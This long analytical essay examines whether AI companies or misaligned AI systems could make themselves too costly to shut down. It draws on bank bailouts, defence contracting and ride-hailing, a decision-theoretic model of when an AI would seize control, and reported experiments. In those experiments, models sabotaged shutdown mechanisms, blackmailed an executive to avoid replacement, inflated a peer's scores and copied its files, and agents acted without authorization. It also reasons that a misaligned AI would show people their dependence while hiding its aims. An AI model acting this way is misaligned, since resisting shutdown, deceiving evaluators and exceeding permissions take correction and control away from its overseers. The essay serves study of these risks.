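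Leicht thinks the episode hurt OpenAI because an implicit guarantee works best when nobody mentions it. Once Friar had spoken, the White House had to refuse in public, and investors who had been counting on a rescue noticed. Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) quoted officials saying the idea was not under consideration. But it is easy to refuse when no company is failing, and the FDIC dropped its own tough policy once Continental was in trouble.

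### Claims that OpenAI was doing it on purpose

Some observers went further than Leicht and saw a plan. In *OpenAI is Playing Race To Becoming Too Big To Fail*, Sam Lessin, a partner at the venture capital firm Slow Ventures, called the backstop comments "a real tell" and was reminded of the years before the 2008 crisis. He also described "narrative engineering", an effort to persuade people that AI would drive American growth. However, he was describing the whole sector, and his only evidence about OpenAI in particular is Friar's remark, which a finance chief who merely wanted cheaper loans might also have made. Leicht also thinks OpenAI has the incentive, but found it hard to believe that the remark was a planned test.

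Warren made the accusation in a letter to Sacks that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. She wrote that OpenAI might have a "deliberate strategy to entangle itself" with the federal government and the rest of the economy, which would force the government to pay. She pointed to its losses, its debt-backed deals and its requests for tax credits and loans. Like the economists who studied bank mergers, she inferred a motive from conduct. She cited no internal document in which anyone at OpenAI gave rescue as a reason for a deal. She suspected the company of seeking public money, and neither she nor Lessin claimed that it wanted protection from an order to stop.

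### How the ties had grown by late 2026

The entanglement is much better documented than the motive. According to Warren's second letter, by January 2026 OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when its revenue was running at $20 billion a year. It had promised to buy $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft, which owned about 27% of OpenAI, and $300 billion from Oracle. The chip maker Nvidia had promised to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, and OpenAI had agreed to buy enough Nvidia systems to draw 10 gigawatts of power. OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it, and most of that debt was on their books rather than OpenAI's.

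Some of this money returns to Nvidia, which invests in a customer that then buys its chips. Unlike the circular lending in Eisert and Eufinger's model, this money pays for real chips and buildings. But the arrangement spreads the damage if demand for AI disappoints, because Nvidia would lose sales and the value of its investment at the same time.

By the autumn of 2026, financial ties within the AI industry had grown. The columnist Daniel Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, reported an October estimate by the International Monetary Fund that 14 deals across the industry since 2023 had combined roughly $300 billion of investment in shares with $650 billion of debt. Nvidia had also guaranteed other parties' obligations, with a maximum exposure of $118 billion.

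The same column contains evidence that lenders were not counting on a rescue of CoreWeave, an OpenAI partner that rents out computing power for AI. CoreWeave had about $50 billion of debt. Some of its bonds were yielding close to 18%, and insuring its debt against default cost about 13% of the sum insured each year. Lenders confident of a government rescue would not have demanded so much. OpenAI or Nvidia might still have a guarantee that CoreWeave lacked.

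In October 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed "systemic" risks (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). A few days later he said that the Treasury was watching AI financing closely, but that the companies paying high interest were a small part of the industry (Bnews, *Bộ trưởng Tài chính Mỹ trấn an lo ngại*). House Democrats were more worried, and their draft resolution against AI bailouts would have Congress refuse both money and "exceptional regulatory support" (Common Dreams, *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*).

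The largest change was the government's interest in becoming a shareholder. In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). In July Altman reportedly discussed offering the government 5% of OpenAI and suggested that other leading AI companies do the same, so that the public could share in the profits, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). By October the administration had announced 43 deals for shares in private companies or rights to acquire them, the biggest of which was an $8.9 billion investment in the chip maker Intel.

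A stake would give the government a financial reason to avoid a shutdown. At OpenAI's late-2025 valuation of $500 billion, a 5% stake would be worth $25 billion. If a shutdown order halved the company's value, it would cost the government $12.5 billion. Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the Cato Institute, raised the general problem in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, saying that the government, as "referee", now has a personal stake in the teams.

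### From rescue to regulatory protection

An AI service keeps running unless somebody stops it, so a provider that failed to win a bailout could still have enough dependent users to make a shutdown order politically difficult.

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to make a provider withdraw a dangerous model for three months. Withdrawal would cost 1,000 firms $1 million each, or $1 billion in all. Leaving the model on carries a 1% chance of a disaster costing $200 billion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. The regulator should order the withdrawal, because the expected harm is twice the cost of withdrawing the model. But each firm knows what it would lose and has a reason to complain, while the eventual victims of a disaster do not know who they are. An agency that uses the model may also complain, as may investors who fear for the provider's income. None of them has to deny that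 the model is dangerous, and the provider does not have to lobby.

Customers and investors would resist different shutdown orders. Customers want the service to continue and may not care who owns it. Investors can tolerate losing one model if the company can still earn money from others. OpenAI's financing ties are therefore most likely to protect it against failure or an order covering the whole company, while a model's users matter more when the order covers only that model.

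Governments already appear to give AI companies regulatory help instead of cash. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, an opinion article from November 2026, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer borrow law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, which give a company money or guarantees, and covert ones, which help it through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. They count a Senate bill to speed up energy projects as a covert bailout, along with a White House request that federal agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. The White House presented the request as an update of outdated rules.

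That request is in tension with what Bessent had said two months earlier, when he insisted that AI companies would get no "liability shield" and could "slow down any time they want to" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). But a government might loosen its rules to beat China, or because it dislikes regulation, without fearing what would happen if an AI company stopped. The article shows that the industry was getting favours, but not whether dependence was the cause.

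Dependence played a clearer part in the treatment of Nvidia. In November 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his post over alleged misconduct that also raised questions about compliance with export controls. Nvidia had recently made up 8% of the S&P 500, the share index on which many Americans' retirement savings depend, and it lost $1.5 trillion in market value. Trump pressed the board to take Huang back, arguing that the United States needed him to stay ahead of China in AI. The board reinstated him on 23 November, less than two weeks after he left. According to Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026), Trump also strongly implied that Huang would not be prosecuted.

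Former Labor Secretary Robert Reich concluded that the government had declared Nvidia too big to fail. But Nvidia was not short of money, and nobody had ordered it to stop. Trump also had other possible reasons to step in, since he owned Nvidia shares and Huang is his friend. Still, he openly cited the company's importance when he intervened for an executive who faced questions about export law. An AI provider threatened with a shutdown order would want officials to reason the same way.

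### Weapons makers and ride-hailing apps

American defence contractors have long spread their work around the country, a practice that Franklin Spinney, a Pentagon analyst, called "political engineering" in *Defense Power Games* (1990). In his account, a contractor places subcontracts in as many important congressional districts as possible, so that by the time a weapon's true cost becomes clear, many members of Congress have jobs in their districts to defend. Spinney paired this with "front loading", which means winning approval for a programme by understating its future cost.

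The F-22 fighter shows the limits of this protection. Its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had suppliers in more than 40 states. When Defense Secretary Robert Gates proposed in 2009 to stop production at 187 aircraft, committees in both houses of Congress voted to fund more. President Obama threatened a veto, and in July the Senate removed the extra money by 58 votes to 40. The suppliers had made the programme harder to end, but a determined president could still do it. A long list of suppliers also doesn't prove political engineering, since a complicated aircraft needs many specialized parts.

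OpenAI can make a similar appeal to local interests. In his letter to the White House, Lehane listed six data centre sites in Texas, New Mexico, Ohio and Wisconsin. He estimated that OpenAI's building plans over the next five years would need the equivalent of 20% of the country's existing workforce in skilled trades such as specialized electrical work. But companies also choose sites for their land and power, so the locations are weak evidence of motive. The jobs are also mostly in construction, so many will end when the buildings are finished, whereas a fighter programme supports its suppliers for as long as production lasts.

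Start-ups have used their customers in much the same way. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017), by Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry, examines companies such as Uber and Airbnb, for which changing the law was an important part of the business plan. Such a company enters a market where the law is unclear or unfavourable and tries to grow "too big to ban" before regulators can respond. If regulators do act against the company, it asks its users to put pressure on them.

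Uber did this in New York in 2015, when Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting the growth of ride-hailing companies. It added a "de Blasio" view to its app that showed users how long they might have to wait under the limit and invited them to write to the city. The city dropped the plan within days. Uber's popularity delayed a limit only until 2018, when the company was much larger and the city froze new licences for most ride-hailing cars.

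Pollman and Barry's evidence is case studies, mostly of companies that became famous, so it cannot show how often the tactic works. But their cases resemble the threat of shutdown more closely than the banking evidence does, because these companies were trying to stop regulators from restricting them, and some had planned to do so from the start. OpenAI had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025, most of whom paid nothing. It could use its app to show them what they would lose if a model were shut down, as easily as a taxi app can show its users a longer wait.

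### The forms entanglement could take

An AI provider could become hard to stop in several ways, and some are much better documented than others.

| Form | Why it would make a shutdown costlier | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investments, debts and purchase commitments | Suppliers and lenders lose income they have borrowed against | Strong: Warren lists OpenAI's main deals and their size |
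| Building sites in many places | Local politicians defend jobs and tax income | Good: Lehane names sites in four states |
| Government shareholding | The state loses money through its own order | Proposed for OpenAI; the state already owns part of Intel |
| Use by government agencies | Officials lose a tool they work with | Some: Lehane mentions work with the national laboratories to speed up permits |
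| Exclusive or preferred integration | Customers have no second supplier ready | Partial: Leicht mentions preferential deals with large companies, which need not prevent them from switching |
| Poor portability | Moving to a rival takes time and money | Plausible, but with little measurement |
| Undisclosed use through resellers | Nobody can tell in advance whom the order would hit | Possible, but with no public count |

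Financial ties are the easiest to trace, but they do not always make a provider harder to replace. Microsoft, for example, owns part of OpenAI and also has rights to its models. If OpenAI went bankrupt, Microsoft might be able to keep some of those models running, and customers could then lose less than the size of the deal suggests.

How easily a customer can switch AI providers depends on what the customer has built. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters can change to another in minutes. A company that has adapted a closed model with its own data usually cannot take the adapted model elsewhere. It would have to repeat the work on a rival's system and then test every process that relied on the old one, so switching would be slow even if the provider did nothing to obstruct it.

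Use through resellers would be the hardest form for an authority to see. A hospital might buy scheduling software from a company that rents its AI from a second company, which relies on OpenAI. The hospital and OpenAI may both be unaware that the hospital depends on OpenAI, even if nobody is keeping a secret, because each company may know only its own suppliers and customers. The arrangement becomes strategic opacity only if somebody who could reveal the chain keeps it hidden to gain from the uncertainty.

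## The case that an AI system could do it on its own behalf

An AI system has no shareholders, so a company's commercial reasons for making people depend on it would not apply. The argument that it would have a reason of its own rests on three premises:

1. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running.
2. Being needed helps a system to keep running, and looks perfectly lawful.
3. From outside, a system that is entrenching itself looks much like one that is simply helpful.

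If all three hold, a misaligned AI would have reason to deepen people's dependence on it, and its operators might notice only good service.

An AI system could plausibly protect itself better by being needed than by making threats, because threats invite a shutdown and useful work tends to bring more work. Its help can also be hard to tell apart from an effort to entrench itself. Suppose an AI agent that manages a hospital's appointments offers to connect them to the laboratory and the pharmacy. Patients would wait less, and the hospital would find the agent harder to replace. The agent would make the same offer whether it cared about the patients or about staying in place.

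The argument depends mostly on the claim about goals. As usually stated, that claim describes what would serve a goal, and does not establish that any existing system has a goal that outlasts its current task. A system whose only goal is to finish a report has a reason to avoid being switched off before the report is done, but none afterwards. Making a hospital dependent takes months, and the benefit comes even later, so only a system with a lasting goal would do it for protection. The other two premises could also describe a good product that has no such goal.

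### Six ways to be hard to unplug

Oliver Sourbut, who wrote *Can't we just unplug it?*, largely set motives aside and asked what makes a system hard to stop. He named six properties:

- *rapidity*: the system gains power faster than people can react;
- *imperceptibility*: people do not notice its power, or its harmful aims, in time;
- *robustness*: it has no single point at which somebody could cut it off;
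- *dependence*: stopping it would damage other things people value;
- *defence*: it can deter or resist a shutdown, for example with weapons, persuasion or legal protection;
- *expansionism*: it copies itself or grows, which tends to bring the other five.

Sourbut separates two kinds of imperceptibility. People may fail to see that a system is becoming powerful, or they may know how powerful it is and fail to see that its aims are harmful. The second kind combines well with dependence, because hidden aims make the harm H of leaving the system on look smaller, while dependence raises the collateral cost C of stopping it. The dependence has to be at least partly visible, since people must suspect a cost to be deterred by it. A misaligned AI would therefore have reason to let people know they needed it while hiding its aims.

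Hidden aims are also hard to rule out. Sourbut points out that nobody can get general guarantees about an algorithm by watching what it does without understanding how it works inside. Years of good service are some evidence that a system is harmless, but a system waiting for a chance to pursue a hidden aim would behave the same way.

The AI system might not have to create the dependence itself because, as Sourbut notes, developers competing for market share already have reasons to build robust systems that many people rely on. He expected dependence to be the first of the six to cause trouble, and thought emotional attachment might matter as much as economic need, as it later did for some users of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

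A reader's comment under the essay takes this further by imagining a society that comes to rely on many limited AI systems until switching them off is unthinkable, even if everyone agrees that they carry a 1% risk of human extinction. A more general AI then emerges from one of these systems and inherits its position. This AI would be indispensable without having engineered or planned it, and would only have to leave society's dependence in place.

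### The British scenarios of 2023

In October 2023 the UK Government published five scenarios for AI in 2030, developed with help from more than 30 experts and not meant as predictions. In "Advanced AI on a knife edge", a large company launches a system that can do almost any intellectual task. The system passes the agreed safety checks, but its evaluators cannot tell whether it has detected that it is being tested and is therefore concealing something. Meanwhile, most people have happily made AI assistants part of their daily lives. One of the scenario's policy questions is how to prevent an existential risk once society depends on such a system.

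The same document treats misalignment and overreliance as separate routes to catastrophe. In the first, an AI system pursues its goals in ways that harm people and avoids being switched off. In the second, people give AI more and more control over critical systems until they are "irreversibly dependent" on something they do not fully understand. The argument about engineered indispensability joins the two routes, since a misaligned system could use that dependence to avoid being switched off.

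The UK Government's companion discussion paper, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, came closer to making this connection. It warned that the cost of restoring human control would rise as the economy came to depend on AI, and that AI might change complex systems in ways that made the technology "hard or risky to extract". This could happen even if no developer intended it. To actively reduce human control, an AI system would need both the disposition to do so and the ability to overcome countermeasures.

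Officials called this threat controversial, and many of the experts thought an existential catastrophe very unlikely. Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control* reported a stronger objection from critics such as the linguist Emily Bender, who consider such warnings irresponsible because they distract from harms that people could fix now. The House of Lords Library also reports that experts disagree about when, if ever, AI systems that actively undermine control will become a significant risk.

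### When an agent would rather fight

A misaligned AI that expected a shutdown could also resist openly. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) worked out when doing so would benefit the AI. The basic model does not include people's dependence on the AI, but there is a clear place to add it.

In the model, an AI system earns a reward of 1 in every period in which it runs. It values a reward one period away at a fraction γ of the same reward now, so a γ close to 1 means that it is far-sighted. In each period there is a probability p that humans shut it down for good. If it cooperates indefinitely, the expected value of its rewards is

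1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

It can instead seize control, which always succeeds. It then loses the current period's reward and pays a one-off cost, here called F, but nobody can ever shut it down. This is worth

γ / (1 − γ) − F.

Fighting is the better choice for the system if the second value is larger than the first. For a far-sighted system with γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per period, cooperation is worth about 50.3 and a takeover without losses is worth 99. The system would therefore fight if the losses from fighting were less than about 48.7, or nearly 49 periods' worth of reward.

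Dependence would reduce p, because people hesitate to switch off what they need. The first row below uses Saklakov's numbers, and the other two apply his formula to smaller probabilities.

| Chance of shutdown per period | Value of cooperating | Fighting pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3 | 48.7 |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.01% | 99.0 | never pays |

Reducing the chance of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% is worth about 40.7 to the system. Entrenchment achieves this without a fight, so it is a substitute for confrontation. If the system had to give up 20 to seize control, it would rather make itself needed as long as that meant giving up less than about 12.

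Dependence could also make confrontation more likely, if people who relied on the system were less able to resist it. Suppose dependence reduced F from 60 to 5 and p from 1% to 0.1%. The system would not have fought before people became dependent, because 60 is more than 48.7, but it would fight afterwards, because 5 is less than 8.

In Saklakov's analysis, humans who know that the AI system would lose nothing by fighting shut it down first, even though they give up its benefits. Dependence makes that sacrifice larger, but it would rarely be worse than losing control altogether. Dependence matters much more when people are unsure. If they see a 5% chance of a takeover that would do 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 50 units. They would switch off the system if losing it did 20 units of harm, but keep it if losing it did 80. A misaligned AI would therefore get the most protection from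 making itself needed while people were still unsure of its aims.

The model works out precisely what follows if an AI system has a lasting, selfish goal, but it provides little evidence about how many systems would have one. Saklakov relies on a theorem by Turner and colleagues that almost all randomly drawn goals favour avoiding shutdown. But developers do not draw goals at random, and training might produce the unusual goals that do not favour avoiding it. Saklakov also finds that a properly aligned system, for which harming people carries an enormous penalty, never fights, however likely shutdown is.

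### What the strategy would require

The 2023 scenario document listed capabilities that might make AI an existential threat, including self-replication and self-improvement. A system trying to make itself indispensable would need neither, but it would have to plan over a long period, maintain the plan across many conversations and copies, influence how people build other systems, and know what the authorities fear.

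AI agents can already complete work that would take a person hours, days or even weeks, according to *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). But someone else sets those tasks, and they end. To make itself indispensable, a system would have to form its own plan and keep to it across many unrelated assignments, and there is much less evidence of that. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of tests for scheming by AI agents, found that agents often needed an explicit goal in their instructions before they schemed reliably. It also warned that later agents might infer such goals from weaker hints.

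Memory is a smaller obstacle than it once was, because many agents can now store information in files or databases and use it in later conversations. Agents can also communicate. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's internal agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The agents had built themselves a message board without permission and took unauthorized actions to help one another. This coordination happened outside a laboratory test, although nothing in the account suggests that the agents were trying to make anyone depend on them. Copies of one model might not even need to communicate. If each copy were slightly more likely to choose designs that kept the model in place, the effects of thousands of separate decisions would add up.

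Present AI systems meet the requirement of influence over design more fully than any other. Programmers increasingly describe what they want and let a model write the code and choose outside software components. Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors cite an analysis of more than 7,700 AI-written files that found security flaws in about 12% of the code. Those flaws were presumably accidents, but they show that a model's choices can reach finished software without anyone catching them. A preference for components that tied a customer to one provider would be harder to catch than a security flaw, because the software would still work.

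A model can learn much of what authorities fear from public records, such as the congressional hearings in which bank regulators explained their reasoning at length. It is harder for the model to learn who would suffer from a particular shutdown, because a chain of resellers can hide users from both the model and its provider. The model might see more of the chain if it worked for several of the firms involved and could combine what it learned.

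### What the experiments have found

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models tasks in a closed test environment that was due to shut down before they had finished. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 trials. Some models interfered even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage, but some models still interfered.

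These models may have resisted interruption only to finish the task. That would still be a safety problem, because a system ought to stop when told to. But a model can resist interruption to finish a task without having any goal of still running next month, so the result only weakly supports the claim about lasting goals.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, came closer to testing a motive for survival in its 2025 study of "agentic misalignment". It gave 16 models from several developers the role of an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails showed that the company would replace the model that day, and that the executive responsible for the replacement was having an affair. In the main version, the model was also assigned the goal of serving American interests, which the company was abandoning. In another version, it had no assigned goal, and its replacement would have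 the same priorities. Anthropic ran each model 100 times per version. The table gives the share of runs in which each of five models resorted to blackmail.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goal | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |

When the models faced only the threat of replacement, nine of the 16 blackmailed the executive in at least a quarter of runs, while the other seven did so in at most 6%. When Anthropic removed both the threat and the conflict, none did. The threat alone was therefore enough for some models to resort to blackmail, but others rarely did unless they also had a goal to defend.

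An assigned goal could also lead models to misbehave when their survival was not at stake. In another scenario, Anthropic assured the models that nobody would replace them and gave them an opportunity to leak secret designs to a competitor that shared their assigned goal. All 16 leaked them at least some of the time.

The third set of experiments tested whether models would protect each other from shutdown. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz asked one model to evaluate another, or to manage the server that held its files, when doing the job honestly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reported that all seven models tested sometimes protected the other one, although nothing in their instructions suggested it. They inflated its scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied its files elsewhere. Gemini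 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good working history with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused openly, and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. The later conference version, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, added Claude Opus 4.5 and found the same tendency.

Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism more often when it knew of another model, in 31% of trials compared with 1% when it was alone. If this behavior carried over to real use, an authority that wanted to withdraw one model could not rely on other models to assess it fairly or help remove it.

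The attempt to replicate the study in *Peer Preservation in LLMs* confirmed the direction of most of the results across five of the models, but not their size. The figures for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The replicators then replaced the threatened model with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, and the models they tested protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This looks more like a general reluctance to harm a colleague than an agreement among AIs to protect each other, although an overseer could not trust an evaluator with either motive.

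### Are the scenarios too artificial?

A model might misbehave in these tests only because of how the researchers wrote them. Anthropic repeatedly adjusted its scenarios to make two of its own models more likely to misbehave, and arranged them so that blackmail seemed the only way out. It had seen no such behaviour in real use. In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a more specific criticism. According to Kahn, its researchers found that the scheming in earlier tests depended largely on prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the model's goal. Without such language, scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing, and businesses hardly ever use it.

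*SchemeArena* similarly found that adding an explicit long-term goal sharply raised the rate of scheming, to between 74% and 81% in all four models tested. Those models, which included OpenAI's o1, were old by late 2026, and some scheming also occurred without any goal or pressure. *Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals* examined the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and found that phrases encouraging long-term thinking had opposite effects depending on the rest of the prompt. The rate of scheming under one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the rate under another.

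Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley work, replied that her team's prompts contained no language stressing the task's importance. The team also repeated one scenario with ordinary commercial software for running AI agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the other model's files. These points address the criticism about wording better than the one about realism, because the company and the threatened model were still fictional.

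To test whether models behave badly because they recognize that a scenario is fictional, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. If those statements reflected what the model was responding to, artificial scenarios make models look better behaved than they are. But, as Anthropic acknowledged, a model's stated reasoning does not always accurately describe what produced its behaviour.

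Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, of 180,000 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026. The think tank found 698 cases, about one per 260 transcripts, in which an AI system acted against its user's intentions or behaved deceptively or covertly. Misconduct therefore occurs outside the laboratory, but the count covers many kinds of it and does not measure how often a system tried to stay in operation.

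Peer protection does not change consistently as models get newer or larger. In a replication of the peer study, larger models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family generally protected their peers less, though not at every step up in size. More reasoning before acting increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash, reduced it in GPT-5.2 and had no consistent effect in the newer Kimi K3. Larger models may protect peers less because safety training works better on them, or because they are better at recognizing a test.

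None of these studies tested whether a model would gradually make people dependent on it. Each gave a model a sudden choice, often with shutdown only hours away, when it was too late to become indispensable. Anthropic also deliberately removed acceptable alternatives, and noted that models preferred ethical means when they had them. Few means are more acceptable than making oneself useful. A model that would never resort to blackmail might still do that, or it might accept replacement, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

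Researchers could test whether an AI agent would make itself hard to replace in order to avoid being replaced. They could have each agent run part of a simulated company for many weeks and let it choose between designs that a successor could easily take over and designs that only it could maintain. Half the agents would learn early on that the company planned to replace them, and the other half that it planned to keep them. One design that was hard to hand over would prove nothing, because helpful agents produce those too. But if the agents that expected replacement consistently built systems that were harder to hand over, helpfulness alone would not explain the difference.

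## The sceptical case: dependence is ordinary and would not protect

Sceptics can explain most dependence on AI as a side effect of trying to help. An AI agent that builds something hard to hand over, for example, may have had no other aim. Sceptics can also argue that dependence would give little protection, because rival providers could take over the work and governments tend to take charge of companies they cannot do without.

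### Dependence without a plot

People come to rely on whatever works well. A business that buys a good AI service finds more uses for it, builds its procedures around it and eventually finds it hard to leave, without anyone having planned this. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, up 1,300% on the year before, and that about 80% of it came from business customers who pay for what they use. Growth that fast would have made many companies dependent on Anthropic even if its managers had never thought about a shutdown.

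Providers may also have commercial reasons to want leaving to be hard. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes said that one hurdle Anthropic had to clear to succeed was becoming so deeply integrated into its customers' work that it would be "almost impossible to switch". He was explaining how the company could keep its customers, and his explanation does not require a wish to deter regulators.

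But a provider or an AI system that wanted protection might do some things that ordinary growth would not explain.

| Sign of design | Why growth would not explain it | Missing data |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for links that make no sense without protection | A firm that only wanted to earn money would not buy them | Internal forecasts, and the price of the alternatives |
| Bunching just above a size at which protection begins | Customers do not care about the threshold | An agreed measure of dependence on AI |
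| Refusing portability that would cost almost nothing | Customers want it | What customers asked for and what they were told |
| Internal documents that give protection as a reason | They would state the motive directly | Board papers, emails and sales instructions |
| An AI system's design choices that make leaving harder without helping the user | A merely helpful system has no reason to make them | Records of the alternatives the system considered |

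The best banking example of paying for protection is the extra premium that Brewer and Jagtiani found in mergers that took banks past $100 billion in assets. Yet banks can pay more near a threshold for other reasons. *Bright Lines*, a policy brief from the Wharton School, found that American banks approaching $10 billion in assets, where the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposes costly requirements, were more likely to buy another bank and paid more for it. Banks of that size could hardly expect a rescue. They probably wanted to grow well past the threshold to spread the cost of the new rules over more business. The act came too late to explain the mergers that Brewer and Jagtiani studied, which took place from 1991 to 2004, but the finding shows why a high price near a threshold is weak evidence that a bank wanted protection.

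Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future purchases of cloud computing, and it must pay much of this however little it uses. A shutdown of the whole company would therefore hurt its suppliers. But a company that expected rapid growth and feared a shortage of computing power would sign the same contracts. The commitments would look more suspicious if Anthropic had turned down cancellable contracts at a similar price. Its lenders do not seem to think the commitments guarantee its survival. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's bonds at BB+, one notch below investment grade, and the yield on its junior debt at about 8.5%.

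Banks gather just below regulatory size thresholds, not just above them as this theory would predict. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026) studied American banks before and after regulators replaced a single $50 billion threshold with several new ones in 2019. Fewer banks then stayed just below $50 billion, and some began to gather just below $100 billion and $250 billion, where stricter rules now started. Several banks still grew past the new thresholds. For those that stayed below, any protection from greater size was apparently worth less than the cost of the stricter rules.

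Regulators also suspect the largest banks of shrinking briefly at the end of the year, when authorities score their importance to the financial system to set their capital requirements. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest banks in the United States, found no clear case of this in data from 2018 to 2023. The dispute is about whether banks try to look less important than they are, the opposite of what engineered indispensability would predict.

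AI has no comparable threshold. The Financial Stability Board (2025), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, found that authorities were still at an early stage in tracking how much financial firms rely on AI, and that they lacked complete data and standard categories. An AI company that wanted to become critical to the banks would not know how much business it needed, and observers would not know where to look for bunching.

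It is unclear whether Continental limited portability by discouraging the smaller banks whose cheques it cleared from keeping a second clearing account elsewhere. The evidence would be in its contracts and letters, which nobody seems to have studied for this purpose.

Anthropic's contracts make leaving fairly easy. Kahn reports that many customers can reduce their usage or cancel with little or no notice. The company has been offering cheaper rates to customers who sign multi-year deals they cannot cancel, but an obvious reason is that its own bills for computing power are fixed. The contracts are weaker evidence of technical portability, such as whether a customer can take an agent's stored instructions and records to a competitor.

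A provider that refused to allow even that might only want to keep its customers, so its refusal would not show that it feared a shutdown order. A better test would be whether it accepted a form of portability that helps no competitor, such as depositing a sealed copy of its model and software with a caretaker who could run them only if the company had to close. A company that cared only about sales would have less reason to refuse, although it might worry about theft.

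**Internal documents.** The House staff attributed Continental's growth to its managers' ambition, and the studies of bank mergers had no documents that revealed the buyers' motives. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for its public share sale does describe how dependence on its products spreads. *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (The New Republic, 2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, individual users of Claude "seed adoption" at work, which grows until whole organizations use it. Dropbox, Slack and Zoom described their free versions in much the same way. This is a plan for selling software, but a company writes a prospectus to attract investors and satisfy lawyers, so it would be unlikely to disclose a plan for deterring regulators there.

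Egressy and Wattenhofer describe an invented bank, V, that took an expensive loan only to change whom the central bank would rescue. An AI agent might make a similar design choice by storing a clinic's booking rules in notes that only it could interpret, even though an ordinary database would serve the patients just as well.

One such choice would prove little, because people leave similar problems behind. Zapier's *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core* describes how companies' AI systems accumulate small adaptations that nobody documents because they were supposed to be temporary. A researcher would need a baseline. Suppose several models each do the same 100 programming jobs. Most of them choose a certain company's components 30 times, but that company's own model chooses them 60 times. The difference would show that the model is biased towards the company's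 products, but not why. The bias could have come from its training data without any wish to survive.

None of these tests has yet shown that an AI company or AI system made itself indispensable to avoid being shut down, and most lack the data to show it. For now, the sceptics have the stronger argument about intent. But unplanned dependence can still deter a shutdown, because an authority that fears the damage has the same reason to hesitate however the dependence arose.

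### Could another provider take over?

Leicht doubted that OpenAI's collapse would destroy much of real value. When he wrote in late 2025, much of the money in the AI boom had been promised for data centres and chips but not yet spent. Other companies could use the existing data centres and hire the engineers, whereas a failed carmaker's factories are expensive to convert. The Economist's *Much of AI boom depends on one company* reached a similar view by imagining that OpenAI had disappeared. Most of OpenAI's 149 investors would survive the loss, and 45 of them also owned part of Anthropic. Its 4,500 employees would lose their stock options but find other work.

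The economist Gary Smith argued in a November 2025 MarketWatch article, quoted in Mind Matters' *If OpenAI fails, would the tech industry suffer?*, that OpenAI's failure would not bankrupt the companies to which it owed money. His argument depends on leverage, the ratio of a firm's assets to its owners' capital. A firm with leverage L goes bankrupt if its assets lose more than 1/L of their value. In 2008 commercial banks had leverage of 10 or more, so a 10% loss could ruin them, and an investment bank with leverage of 40 could survive a loss of only 2.5%. Most large technology companies borrow little. A company with assets of 100 and debts of 20 has leverage of 1.25 and could lose 80% of its assets before it became insolvent.

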